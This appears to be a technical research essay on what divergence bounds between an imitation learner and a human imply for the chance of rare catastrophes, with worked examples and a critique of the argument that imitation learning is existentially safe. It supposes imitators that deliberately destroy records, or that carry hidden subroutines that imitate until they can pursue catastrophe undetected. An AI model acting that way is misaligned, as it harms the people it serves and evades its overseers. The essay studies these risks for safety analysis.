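# What a divergence bound between an imitator and a human says about the probability of rare catastrophic actions

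## An imitator, a human, and an event the human almost never causes

An imitator is a system that learns to act by predicting what a demonstrator, usually a human, would do in its place. This branch of machine learning is called imitation learning, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists robotics, self-driving cars and text generation among its uses. Large language models start as imitators. Before any other training, they learn to continue a text as the people who wrote such texts did.

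AI safety researchers are interested in imitators because of a short argument. Humans almost never cause a particular catastrophe, and an imitator behaves very nearly as a human would, so the imitator almost never causes the catastrophe either.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who gained it would then accept extinction. Anyone could tell a system that did both from a human, so it would be a terrible imitation. An advanced imitator will likely imitate well, so it would likely not do both. Most of the paper rebuts six accounts of how an imitator might do so anyway. In several of them, a subroutine inside the imitator hijacks its behaviour.

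Cohen and Hutter put no numbers on this argument, but its last step needs them. Suppose an imitator copies a human perfectly, except that it causes a catastrophe once in a thousand runs and the human would cause one once in a billion. An examiner would easily tell a catastrophic run from human behaviour, but someone who inspects 200 of the imitator's runs has an 82 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe. The imitation is superb by most everyday standards, yet the imitator is a million times more likely than the human to cause the catastrophe. Whether the last step holds therefore depends on what "very nearly" means, and so on how one measures the distance between the imitator and the human.

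The question would not matter if the imitator were perfect, but real imitators fall short. Christiano observes in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how the system approximates an objective it cannot meet exactly. For example, a robot might be too clumsy to stack blocks as a human does, but able to fail in just the way the human sometimes fails. If its designers choose any of several natural measures of closeness, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, even though they did not want that behavior.

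### Probabilities of whole courses of behaviour

A course of behaviour, or course for short, consists of every action and everything the surroundings send back, from the start of a task to its end. Let $H$ be the probability distribution over courses when the human acts, and $M$ the distribution when the imitator acts in the same position. The catastrophic event $C$ is the set of courses in which the catastrophe happens. The probability that the human causes it is $h = H(C)$, and the probability that the imitator does is $m = M(C)$.

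No human has ever taken control over humanity, but that record includes both people who would not have done it and people who could not. The relevant probability, $h$, is that the human would cause the catastrophe in the same position as the imitator. If the imitator has powers and access that no demonstrator ever had, $h$ assumes the human has them too, and nobody has measured that probability. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of the idea, raises a related worry that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case imitations of them may not be either. These points don't affect the mathematics, which takes $h$ as given, but they do bear on whether anyone can justify assigning it a very small value.

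Whole courses matter, rather than single actions, because each action affects the situations that follow. In Foster and colleagues' description, the surroundings supply a first situation, the policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) picks an action, the surroundings respond with a new situation, and so on to the end. A small early slip can carry the imitator into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it imitates worse and so drifts further. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved a version of the safety argument for one specially designed learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They start from the same observation, that one mistake can lead to completely different events, so the bad event in their theorem is a set of whole histories.

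Training methods, however, often control the error at each step, so we have to convert the per-step guarantee into one for the whole course, which can be much weaker. The probability of a course is a product, with one factor for each action and one for each response of the surroundings. If the surroundings respond in the same way whoever acts, their factors cancel when we divide the imitator's probability of a course by the human's, leaving the product of the ratios for the single actions. Suppose the imitator is never more than 1 percent more likely than the human to take any given action, so that each ratio is at most 1.01. Over 1,000 actions, the imitator can still be $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times more likely to follow a particular course. The product can pass 1,000 as early as the 695th action.

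That is a worst case, in which every ratio deviates in the same direction. Average errors can grow too. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per action, in situations the human reaches, can become an error of up to $T^2\varepsilon$ over $T$ actions once the imitator reaches situations of its own. Foster and colleagues avoid much of this growth by analysing whole courses directly. The cancellation also assumes that the surroundings respond to both actors in the same way, which Cohen and colleagues call fairness. People who know they are dealing with a machine may well respond differently, and then $H$ and $M$ differ even if the imitator copies every action perfectly.

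### The likelihood ratio

For a single course $x$, the likelihood ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{M(x)}{H(x)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the imitator and the human are equally likely to follow the course, and a ratio of 20 means the imitator is twenty times as likely to follow it. The matching quantity for the whole catastrophic event is $m/h$, the amplification. Cohen and colleagues explain why amplification matters more than the difference $m - h$. They write that a rise from a 1 percent chance to a 2 percent chance should worry us much less than a rise from $10^{-9}$ to 1 percent. The difference is about one percentage point in both cases, but the amplification is 2 in the first and ten million in the second.

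To connect the amplification with the ratios of single courses, add up the imitator's probability over all the courses in $C$, and write each $M(x)$ as $H(x)\,r(x)$:

$$m = \sum_{x \in C} M(x) = \sum_{x \in C} H(x)\, r(x).$$

Then divide by $h$:

$$\frac{m}{h} = \sum_{x \in C} \frac{H(x)}{h}\, r(x).$$

The weights $H(x)/h$ are the probabilities of the different catastrophic outcomes, given that the human has caused a catastrophe. They add up to 1, so the amplification is the average of $r$ over the outcomes in $C$, weighted by $H$. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) uses the same identity to study how far an adversary can raise a classifier's error rate by distorting its data within a divergence limit. The paper calls this increase "event inflation".

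A small table with invented numbers illustrates the identity. In this example, an assistant looks after a company's computers for a month, and the catastrophe is the permanent loss of all the company's records.

| Outcome | Human, $H$ | Imitator, $M$ | Ratio, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work finished | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Work unfinished, no harm done | 0.099999999 | 0.0999959984 | 0.99996 |
| Records destroyed by a slip (in $C$) | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2 |
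| Records destroyed on purpose (in $C$) | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20,000 |

Here $h$ is $10^{-9}$. Slips make up 80 percent of the human's catastrophes and deliberate acts 20 percent, so the amplification is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 20{,}000 = 4{,}001.6$. Adding the last two entries in the imitator's column gives $m = 4.0016 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 4,001.6 times $h$. Nearly all of the amplification comes from the deliberate acts, even though the human commits them less often than slips. The two columns of probabilities never differ by more than about four parts in a million, so someone who compared them by subtraction would think the imitator was close to perfect.

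The average of $r$ over all outcomes under $H$ is exactly 1, because $\sum_x H(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x M(x) = 1$. This holds for every imitator, however bad, that keeps to courses the human might follow. The catastrophic outcomes have a total weight of only $10^{-9}$ in that average, so $r$ could average as much as a billion within $C$ while the overall average stayed at 1. Rare events are difficult because most measures of closeness are averages over everything that might happen, and a catastrophe that the human almost never causes hardly counts in an average taken over the human's behaviour. The difference between measures that matters here is how heavily they penalise a very large $r$ on a very unlikely course.

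The identity does not cover an imitator that sometimes follows a course the human would never follow, because $H(x)$ is then zero and the ratio has no finite value. Aigner-Horev and colleagues exclude this case by allowing the adversary only distributions that give probability zero to everything that has probability zero in the original. This is a substantive requirement for an imitator, and some guarantees do not include it. A bound on total variation, for example, allows $m$ to be as large as the budget even when $h$ is zero.

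### Four kinds of guarantee

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. A guarantee sets an upper bound, called the budget, on the divergence between $M$ and $H$. The budget implies an upper bound on $m$. For rare events, it helps to ask how the bound on $m$ changes if the human becomes ten times more careful, so that $h$ drops from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-10}$.

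Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $H$ and $M$ give to any one event. A bound on it is additive, so $m$ can exceed $h$ by up to the bound, however small $h$ is. If the bound is 0.01, switching to the more careful human lowers the upper limit on $m$ by less than one part in ten million.

The KL divergence from imitator to human averages the logarithm of $r$ over the imitator's behaviour. The ceiling it gives falls only logarithmically as $h$ falls. With the same budget of 0.01, a tenfold drop in $h$ lowers the ceiling by about 15 percent.

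With a Rényi divergence of finite order, which counts large ratios more heavily, the ceiling on $m$ scales as a power of $h$. At order two the power is 1/2, so if the human becomes ten times more careful, the ceiling falls by a factor of about 3.2. As the order grows, the power approaches 1. The limiting case is the max-divergence, which caps $r$ on every course. There the ceiling is a fixed multiple of $h$, so a tenfold drop in $h$ lowers the ceiling tenfold. A single lemma in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) covers both the finite-order and max-divergence cases.

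The choice of divergence greatly affects how probable a rare action can become. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares two of these divergences on one rare action, which the original policy takes with probability $p$. Under a fixed KL budget, a new policy can raise that probability to the order of $1/\log(1/p)$. Under a fixed budget of chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of $r$ over the original policy's actions and belongs with the power guarantees, it can reach only the order of $\sqrt{p}$. For a one-in-a-billion action, these are about 0.05 and 0.00003, leaving aside constants that depend on the budget. Developers commonly use KL, the more lenient of the two, to hold a language model near a purely predictive base policy while they train it for reward. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) investigates the problems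 with this practice.

### One chance in a billion

We can compare all of these guarantees using one example. Suppose the human causes the catastrophe with probability $h = 10^{-9}$ per course, and the guarantee has a budget of 0.01. For each guarantee, we ask how large the imitator's probability $m$ can be under this budget, and what budget would guarantee that $m$ is at most $10^{-6}$, an amplification of at most 1,000.

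A budget of 0.01 is strict for ordinary purposes. In total variation, an examiner who reads one course and guesses who produced it is at most one percentage point more likely to answer "the imitator" when that is true than when it is false. A target of $10^{-6}$ sounds generous by comparison, since it lets the imitator be a thousand times as likely as the human to cause the event.

No budget on any of these divergences, not even zero, can lower the upper bound on $m$ below $h$. An imitator that matches the human exactly has zero divergence on every measure, so it satisfies every budget, and its $m$ equals $h$. Making a system safer than the human therefore requires something other than closeness to the human.

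The expected number of catastrophes grows in proportion to the number of runs, for the imitator and the human alike. Over a million runs, an imitator with $m = 10^{-6}$ would cause one catastrophe on average, while an exact copy of the human would cause a thousandth of one. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in $n$ runs is $1 - (1-m)^n$. For a million runs, this is 63 percent for the imitator and 0.1 percent for the exact copy. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a formula of this form, with a separate probability for each query, to estimate the risk of a whole deployment. They note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Over a billion runs, even the exact copy would cause one catastrophe on average, and an imitator that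 only just meets the target of $10^{-6}$ would cause a thousand.

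## Reducing any divergence bound to a single event

A budget limits the divergence between $M$ and $H$ over whole courses of behaviour, but here we only need to compare the probability of $C$. Suppose we record only whether the catastrophe happened in each course. The record is "catastrophe" with probability $h$ when the human acts and $m$ when the imitator acts. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions is at most the divergence between $M$ and $H$.

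The inequality holds because discarding information cannot make two actors easier to tell apart. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove it for Rényi divergences of every order, including KL and the max-divergence. It also holds when the record is unreliable, as when a monitor sometimes misses a catastrophe.

### Merging outcomes

The proof is short for a large family called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average, over the human's behaviour, of a convex function $f$ of the likelihood ratio:

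$$D_f(M\|H) = \sum_x H(x)\, f(r(x)), \qquad f(1) = 0.$$

Each choice of $f$ gives a different divergence. For example, $r \log r$ gives imitator-to-human KL, and $(r-1)^2$ gives chi-squared. *Bounds Among f-Divergences* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) lists eleven examples. A Rényi divergence of finite order is an increasing function of an f-divergence, so whatever we prove for f-divergences carries over to it.

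A convex function has a graph that never bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $f(r)$ is then at least $f$ of the average of $r$. Apply this separately to the courses inside $C$ and to those outside it. Inside $C$, the average of $r$ is the amplification, $m/h$, as the previous section showed. Outside $C$, by the same argument, it is $(1-m)/(1-h)$. The two groups have weights $h$ and $1-h$ under the human, so

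$$D_f(M\|H) \;\ge\; h\, f\!\left(\frac{m}{h}\right) + (1-h)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-m}{1-h}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the divergence between the two coins. A budget on the left-hand side therefore rules out every $m$ for which the right-hand side exceeds that budget.

Merging outcomes can lower the divergence. In the earlier example of the assistant that looks after a company's computers, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.080 over the four outcomes, but only 0.016 if we record just whether the assistant destroyed the records. It drops because merging averages the very different ratios for slips and deliberate acts. This raises the question of whether an argument that kept all four outcomes would give a lower ceiling on $m$.

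### The worst imitator that a budget allows

No such argument exists, because some imitator reaches the ceiling exactly. To build it, take the human's distribution and multiply it by one constant inside $C$ and by another outside:

$$M^*(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{m}{h}\, H(x) & \text{if } x \in C, \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-m}{1-h}\, H(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

These probabilities add up to 1, and the catastrophe has probability $m$. The ratio takes just one value inside $C$ and one outside, so there is nothing to average and Jensen's inequality becomes an equality. The divergence between $M^*$ and $H$ is exactly the divergence between the coins. Now raise $m$ until that divergence reaches the budget. The result is the extremal imitator, and no other imitator within the budget has a higher $m$. (If the budget is so large that even $m = 1$ falls within it, the ceiling is simply 1.)

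With probability $m$, the extremal imitator behaves just as the human would in a run that ends in catastrophe, and otherwise just as the human would in a run that does not. With a chi-squared bound of 0.01 and a human catastrophe probability of $h = 10^{-9}$, the largest possible $m$ is about $3.16 \times 10^{-6}$. The extremal imitator then produces each catastrophic run about 3,160 times as often as the human does, and every other run about 0.0003 percent less often.

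The formula for the coins depends on $C$ only through $h$, so two catastrophes that the human would cause with equal probability have the same ceiling, whether they involve a single command or months of preparation. Suppose there are a thousand possible catastrophes, no two of which can happen in the same run, and the human causes each with probability $10^{-9}$. Under the chi-squared budget, their separate ceilings add up to about 0.0032. Treating "any of the thousand" as one event with $h = 10^{-6}$ gives a ceiling of about 0.0001, roughly 31 times lower. The combined ceiling is lower because an imitator that reaches the ceiling for one catastrophe uses the whole budget on it, so it can't also reach the ceilings for the others.

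A large enough budget removes the protection. Suppose an imitator follows the human's distribution conditioned on the catastrophe, so that it always causes the catastrophe and $m = 1$. Van Erven and Harremoës calculate that such a distribution has a Rényi divergence of $\log(1/h)$ from the original at every order. For $h = 10^{-9}$ that is 20.7 nats. A budget of at least that size allows this imitator, whether the budget is on KL, the max-divergence or any Rényi divergence between them.

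### Where the reduction comes from

This result predates the worry about imitators and comes from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that remain acceptable under every probability distribution near an estimated one. Some of these problems include chance constraints, which limit how often something may go wrong. For example, an investor might require that a portfolio miss its target at most 5 percent of the time. Jiang and Guan (2013) proved in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* that meeting such a limit for every distribution within a given divergence of the estimate is equivalent to meeting a stricter limit under the estimate alone.

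Their version instead gives how careful the human must be for the imitator to be safe enough. Suppose we want $m$ to be at most $10^{-6}$, with a chi-squared budget of 0.01. The stricter limit is then about $10^{-10}$, so the human must be ten times more careful than the one in the running example. Under total variation, the stricter limit is the target minus the budget, so no human is careful enough when the target is smaller than the budget, because the limit is then negative.

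Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss credit Jiang and Guan, along with another 2013 paper on chance constraints, for the fact that the worst case depends on an event only through its probability. They call the function that takes $h$ to the largest allowed $m$ the event-inflation map, and use its steepness to work out how much data a classifier needs. They show that for chi-squared and the other power divergences, the map is steepest for rare events. In the running example, raising $h$ from one billionth to two billionths raises the ceiling from 3.16 to 4.47 millionths, an increase about 1,300 times as large as the change in $h$. Small absolute errors in an estimate of the human's probability can therefore cause much larger absolute errors in the ceiling, although doubling $h$ raises the ceiling by only 41 percent.

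### How the cost of a large ratio sets the ceiling

The formula for the coins becomes simpler when $h$ is tiny. Since $r$ averages 1 under $H$, adding any multiple of $r-1$ to $f$ leaves the divergence unchanged, as Sason and Verdú note. We can therefore pick a version of $f$ that is flat at $r = 1$. As long as $m$ is small, the ratio outside $C$ is very close to 1, so the second term hardly counts. The largest $m$ then solves, approximately,

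$$h\, f\!\left(\frac{m}{h}\right) = \text{budget}.$$

With $r = m/h$, the left-hand side equals $m$ times $f(r)/r$, so $f(r)/r$ is the amount of the divergence bound that the imitator uses up for each unit of probability it puts on the catastrophe. If the human becomes more careful, $h$ falls, and $r$ rises if $m$ stays the same. Whether the imitator can keep the same $m$ without exceeding the bound depends on whether $f(r)/r$ rises too.

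| Divergence | $f(r)$ | Price $f(r)/r$ for large $r$ | Ceiling on $m$ as $h$ shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\max(r-1,\,0)$ | 1 | stops at a floor |
| Triangular discrimination | $(r-1)^2/(r+1)$ | 1 | stops at a floor |
| Jensen–Shannon | $r\log r-(1+r)\log\frac{1+r}{2}$ | $\log 2$ | stops at a floor |
| KL, human to imitator | $r-1-\log r$ | 1 | stops at a floor |
| KL, imitator to human | $r\log r-r+1$ | about $\log r$ | falls like $1/\log(1/h)$ |
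| Chi-squared | $(r-1)^2$ | about $r$ | falls like $h^{1/2}$ |
| Power of order $\alpha > 1$ | $\dfrac{r^\alpha-\alpha r+\alpha-1}{\alpha-1}$ | about $\dfrac{r^{\alpha-1}}{\alpha-1}$ | falls like $h^{1-1/\alpha}$ |

In the first four rows, the divergence from the event levels off as the ratio of the imitator's probability to the human's grows. It is about the same at a ratio of a trillion as at a ratio of a million, so making the human more careful eventually stops lowering the bound on the imitator's probability. The divergence stays finite even for actions the human would never take. In the last three rows, the divergence keeps growing with the ratio, so a more careful human keeps lowering the bound, but very slowly where the growth is logarithmic.

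Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, proved a precise version of this rule. They wanted to know how badly an insurer might underestimate the chance of an enormous claim if its model of claims were slightly wrong. As the threshold for "enormous" rises, the model's probability $h$ of exceeding it tends to zero. If $f(r)/r$ grows without limit, they show that the worst $m$ approaches $h\,f^{-1}(\text{budget}/h)$, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1. If $f(r)/r$ levels off at some value $s$, the worst $m$ approaches a floor $\ell$ that solves

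$$s\,\ell + f(1-\ell) = \text{budget}.$$

The printed theorem has a minus sign instead of the plus, but the paper's worked examples fit the plus. The term $f(1-\ell)$ is what remains of the second coin term, which no longer vanishes because $m$ does not shrink to zero.

For triangular discrimination, a budget of $\delta$ gives a floor of $2\delta/(2+\delta)$. At a budget of 0.01, the floor is 0.00995 for triangular discrimination and about 0.014 for Jensen–Shannon. So even if the human would cause the catastrophe only once in $10^{100}$ runs, neither guarantee rules out an imitator that causes it about once in a hundred runs. The theorem doesn't cover total variation, because it requires a smooth $f$ and total variation's $f$ has a corner at $r = 1$. In that case, the coin formula is easy to solve directly.

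Birghila and colleagues also applied the power case to 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims. In their fitted model, multiplying an already high claim threshold by ten makes claims above it about 107 times rarer. In the worst case allowed by a power divergence of order 2.86, it makes them only about 21 times rarer. The budget, which they estimated at 0.01, affects how high the worst-case probabilities of very large claims are, but the order alone determines how quickly those probabilities fall as the threshold rises.

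### Is the worst case contrived?

One might object that nobody would end up with the extremal imitator, which copies the human perfectly except in its probability of catastrophe. A real learner's mistakes are probably more scattered.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) make a similar complaint about machine learning. They studied classifiers trained to withstand the worst change in their data within an f-divergence budget. They proved that a classifier's worst-case error rate rises strictly with its ordinary error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 100 percent, as the reduction predicts when the event is a classification error. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so training for the worst case has no advantage over ordinary training. Hu and colleagues attribute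 this to the adversary's freedom to set the ratio for each data point separately. They propose sorting the data into groups and requiring a single ratio within each group.

We can likewise sort the assistant's runs by the kind of work involved, such as routine maintenance or recovery from an attack. Suppose the imitator may do a different mix of work from the human, but behaves exactly as the human would within each kind. Then $m$ is a weighted average of the human's catastrophe rates for the different kinds of work, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the human's rate is at most $10^{-8}$ for every kind of work, then $m$ is also at most $10^{-8}$, whatever the budget.

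This assumption requires the imitator to match the human's probability of catastrophe within every group, which is nearly what we set out to prove. Hu and colleagues say that users must supply the groups from their own knowledge of how the data might change, rather than infer them from the data. Ordinary testing could not confirm that the imitator and the human match on an event with a probability of one in a billion.

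Weaker assumptions would also rule out the extremal imitator. Since $m/h$ is the average of $r$ inside $C$, if $r$ stays below some number $R$ on catastrophic courses, then $m \le R\,h$, whatever the value of $r$ on harmless courses. Another way is to find a step that every route to the catastrophe must include, such as disabling the backups. The imitator cannot cause the catastrophe more often than it takes that step, and testers can count attempts at the step and stop each run before any harm is done. If they see none in three million independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that $m$ is at most about $10^{-6}$, provided the imitator behaves in deployment as it did in the tests.

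Without knowledge of this sort, I would not dismiss the worst case as a mathematical curiosity.

An imitator's divergence from the human can come from a learner's scattered mistakes or from deliberate pressure toward the catastrophe. If a hijacking subroutine of the kind Cohen and Hutter discuss pursued the catastrophe while keeping the imitator within the divergence bound, its most effective strategy would be the extremal imitator $M^*$. Likewise, if training rewards a system only for outcomes in $C$ and holds it within a fixed divergence of the human, the highest-scoring policy is $M^*$.

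## Total variation and Hellinger distance: a fixed allowance added to the human's probability

Total variation comes closest to the everyday idea of two actors being hard to tell apart, but it protects poorly against rare events. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the imitator and the human give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) \;=\; \max_A \,|M(A) - H(A)| \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |M(x) - H(x)|.$$

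The event with the largest gap is the set of all courses of action that the imitator is more likely than the human to follow. Sason and Verdú define total variation without the factor of one half, so their values are twice as large.

The catastrophe $C$ is one of the events in that maximum. A budget of $\delta$ on total variation therefore gives, with no further work,

$$m \le h + \delta.$$

If the total variation distance between the imitator and the human is $\delta$, we can run them side by side, with their random choices arranged so that they act the same way in all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs. When the imitator causes a catastrophe, either the human causes it too, which has probability at most $h$, or the two have acted differently, which has probability $\delta$. The imitator's probability of catastrophe is therefore at most $h + \delta$. Total variation limits how often the two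 act differently, but not what the imitator does in those runs.

The worst-case imitator causes a catastrophe in every run where it departs from the human. With $\delta = 0.01$, it acts as the human does in 99 runs out of 100 and causes a catastrophe in the other, so it attains the bound. Even if the human never causes a catastrophe ($h = 0$), an imitator can cause one in 1 run out of 100 while staying within distance $\delta$ of the human.

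In the running example, with $h = 10^{-9}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the ceiling on $m$ is 0.010000001, ten million times the human's probability. Guaranteeing that $m$ is at most $10^{-6}$ requires $\delta$ to be at most $9.99 \times 10^{-7}$, about ten thousand times smaller. For an assistant that takes a thousand actions per run, it would be enough to keep the total variation at each action to about one in a billion, in every situation that could arise.

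One advantage of the allowance is that nobody needs to know $h$ precisely. If the human's true probability were one in a million instead of one in a billion, the ceiling would rise only from 0.010000001 to 0.010001. The allowance also covers all catastrophes together, so however many kinds there are, the probability that the imitator causes at least one exceeds the human's by at most 0.01.

Even a strict limit on total variation does not imply any of the stronger guarantees. Sason and Verdú note that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while the KL divergence between them is arbitrarily large. In their paper on optimisers held near a base policy, Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation constraint, only the actions that the optimiser rates best gain probability, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted human. An optimiser that rated a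 catastrophic action best would therefore add the whole allowance to that action's probability.

### Hellinger distance

The squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$d^2 \;=\; \sum_x \left(\sqrt{M(x)} - \sqrt{H(x)}\right)^2.$$

The squared Hellinger distance, $d^2$, runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no courses in common. Some authors halve it. It matters for imitators because theorists can bound it, and Foster and colleagues prove such a bound over whole courses for ordinary imitation training.

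Squared Hellinger distance is an f-divergence, with $f(r) = (\sqrt{r} - 1)^2$, so we can again record only whether the catastrophe happened. This gives

$$\left(\sqrt{m} - \sqrt{h}\right)^2 + \left(\sqrt{1-m} - \sqrt{1-h}\right)^2 \le d^2.$$

The second term is never negative, so we can drop it. Taking square roots and rearranging,

$$m \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{h} + d\right)^2 \;=\; h + 2d\sqrt{h} + d^2.$$

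As the human becomes more careful, the first two terms of the bound vanish and $d^2$ remains. Dropping the term for the action not occurring from the squared Hellinger distance loosens the bound only slightly here. If we keep that term and set $h = 0$, the exact ceiling is $d^2 - d^4/4$, which is 0.009975 for $d^2 = 0.01$.

In the running example, a budget of 0.01 on $d^2$ allows $m$ to be about 0.01. To guarantee that $m$ is at most $10^{-6}$, we need $d^2$ to be at most about $9.4 \times 10^{-7}$. These numbers are almost the same as for total variation, so the Hellinger bound may seem no better.

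The gain appears when someone already has a bound on $d^2$ and wants to know what it implies for $C$. The obvious route is to convert it into a bound on total variation and then add that to $h$. One of the inequalities that Sason and Verdú collect does the conversion:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) \;\le\; d\,\sqrt{1 - d^2/4}.$$

For small $d$, the right-hand side is almost exactly $d$, rather than $d^2$. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 then guarantees only that the total variation is at most about 0.1, so $m$ could be as high as 0.1. The direct bound is ten times lower. At $d^2 = 10^{-6}$, the direct bound is $1.06 \times 10^{-6}$, while the bound through total variation is 0.001, about 940 times higher.

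The detour loses so much because total variation, unlike Hellinger distance, treats all shifts of probability alike. In the example of the assistant that looks after a company's computers, suppose the human is equally likely to start the month with backups or with software updates. One imitator starts with backups 60 percent of the time and otherwise matches the human. A second imitator matches the human except that it destroys the company's records in 10 percent of runs. Both have a total variation of about 0.1 from the human, but the squared Hellinger distance is 0.010 for the first and 0.103 for the second.

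A bound of about 0.01 on $d^2$ allows the first imitator and excludes the second, but converting it to total variation loses this distinction. A shift among common outcomes changes the likelihood ratio only slightly, here from 1 to 1.2 or 0.8, and near 1 the function $(\sqrt{r}-1)^2$ grows only as the square of the change. The ratio is enormous for a catastrophe that the human almost never causes, and nearly all the probability the imitator puts there is added to $d^2$.

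Hellinger distance also tracks how quickly evidence builds up over repeated runs. For $n$ independent runs, the squared distance $d_n^2$ between the two sets of results satisfies

$$1 - \frac{d_n^2}{2} = \left(1 - \frac{d^2}{2}\right)^n.$$

With one run, the best possible judge could distinguish either imitator from the human equally well. With 20 runs from a single source, the judge could correctly identify the source 67 percent of the time for the imitator that prefers backups and 94 percent of the time for the one that destroys records.

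Learning theorists use similar bounds. A lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) implies that $m \le 3h + 4d^2$. This is looser than the bound above, since $(\sqrt{h}+d)^2$ never exceeds $2h + 2d^2$, but the lemma also covers quantities other than yes-or-no events, such as the cost of the damage, if they have a known maximum. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) includes a Hellinger bound on events that removes an earlier result's requirement that the event be at least as likely under the first distribution as under the second. No such refinement can remove the allowance, because an imitator with $m = d^2 - d^4/4$ exists even when $h$ is zero.

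### What a judge can tell from one transcript

Total variation has an exact meaning in terms of telling an imitator from a human. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between the two, and hands a judge the transcript of one complete run. The judge decides in advance on a set $A$ of transcripts to attribute to the imitator. The judge's chance of being right is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}M(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - H(A)\bigr) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(M(A) - H(A)\bigr).$$

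If the total variation is $\delta$, the best choice of $A$ makes the last bracket equal to $\delta$, so the best judge is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2}$. At $\delta = 0.01$ that is 50.5 percent, barely better than guessing.

This applies to the best possible judge, who knows both distributions exactly. If a real judge scores 50.5 percent, the total variation might still be large, because the judge might have missed differences between the imitator and the human. This matters less for a catastrophe that anyone would recognise. The judge can always answer "imitator" when the catastrophe happens and guess otherwise, which is right with probability at least $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m-h}{4}$, so the score of any judge who does no worse than this rule still gives an upper bound on $m$.

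### Is a catastrophic imitator easy to distinguish?

Cohen and Hutter's main argument relies on this kind of comparison, because they expect an imitator that caused extinction to be "easily distinguishable" from any human. They add that training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from humans, which they regard as fundamentally safe, so anyone who expects imitation to cause a catastrophe should have to justify every step of the story.

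The argument works against an imitator that reliably causes the catastrophe. If $m$ is close to 1, a judge can almost always identify the imitator from a single transcript, so the total variation from the human is also close to 1. Even a mediocre imitation rules this out. For example, if the best judge is right 75 percent of the time, the total variation is 0.5, and $m$ can be at most about one half.

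The earlier imitator causes the catastrophe once in a thousand runs and otherwise matches the human. A judge could easily distinguish the catastrophic run from human behaviour, but the other 999 contain nothing to recognise. A judge with one transcript can therefore correctly identify whether it came from the imitator or the human at most 50.05 percent of the time.

More transcripts help the judge, provided they all come from the same source. The table shows how often the best judge would be right for three imitators that differ from the human only in the probability of the catastrophe, with $h = 10^{-9}$.

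| Imitator's probability of catastrophe, $m$ | 1 transcript | 1,000 transcripts | 1,000,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.05% | 81.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50.00005% | 50.05% | 81.6% |

Using one-transcript comparisons to establish that $m$ is at most $10^{-6}$ would require showing that the best judge is right no more than 50.00005 percent of the time. Measuring a success rate that precisely would take about a trillion rounds, while counting catastrophes directly, in tests where they do no harm, takes only about three million runs. Outside such tests, a judge can identify the imitator by its catastrophe only after the harm has happened.

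One reasonable reply is that Cohen and Hutter never claimed a probability of one in a billion. They argue that an imitator would "very likely" not cause extinction and that the risk is small. If one run covers the system's entire deployment, a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe is compatible with what they wrote, though many people would find a 0.1 percent chance of extinction alarming. If a run is a single task and the system carries out a thousand of them independently, each with that same 0.1 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent, which is not small.

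Their practical conclusion also compares imitators with agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. Closeness in total variation supports part of that contrast, since it excludes an imitator that seizes control whenever it can. They don't need a bound of $10^{-6}$ to argue that an imitator close to the human in total variation is less dangerous than a planner that would reliably seize control.

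Cohen and Hutter could also reply that the once-in-a-thousand imitator is a strange thing for training to produce. In answering one of the contrary arguments, they call a model "curiously cumbersome" if it acts like a human in most contexts and like an optimal planner in a few special ones. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to move to a better explanation of the data if one lies close to the current one. They also argue that training would gradually remove a hidden subroutine that imitates only until it has a chance to act, though they concede that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the system's architecture.

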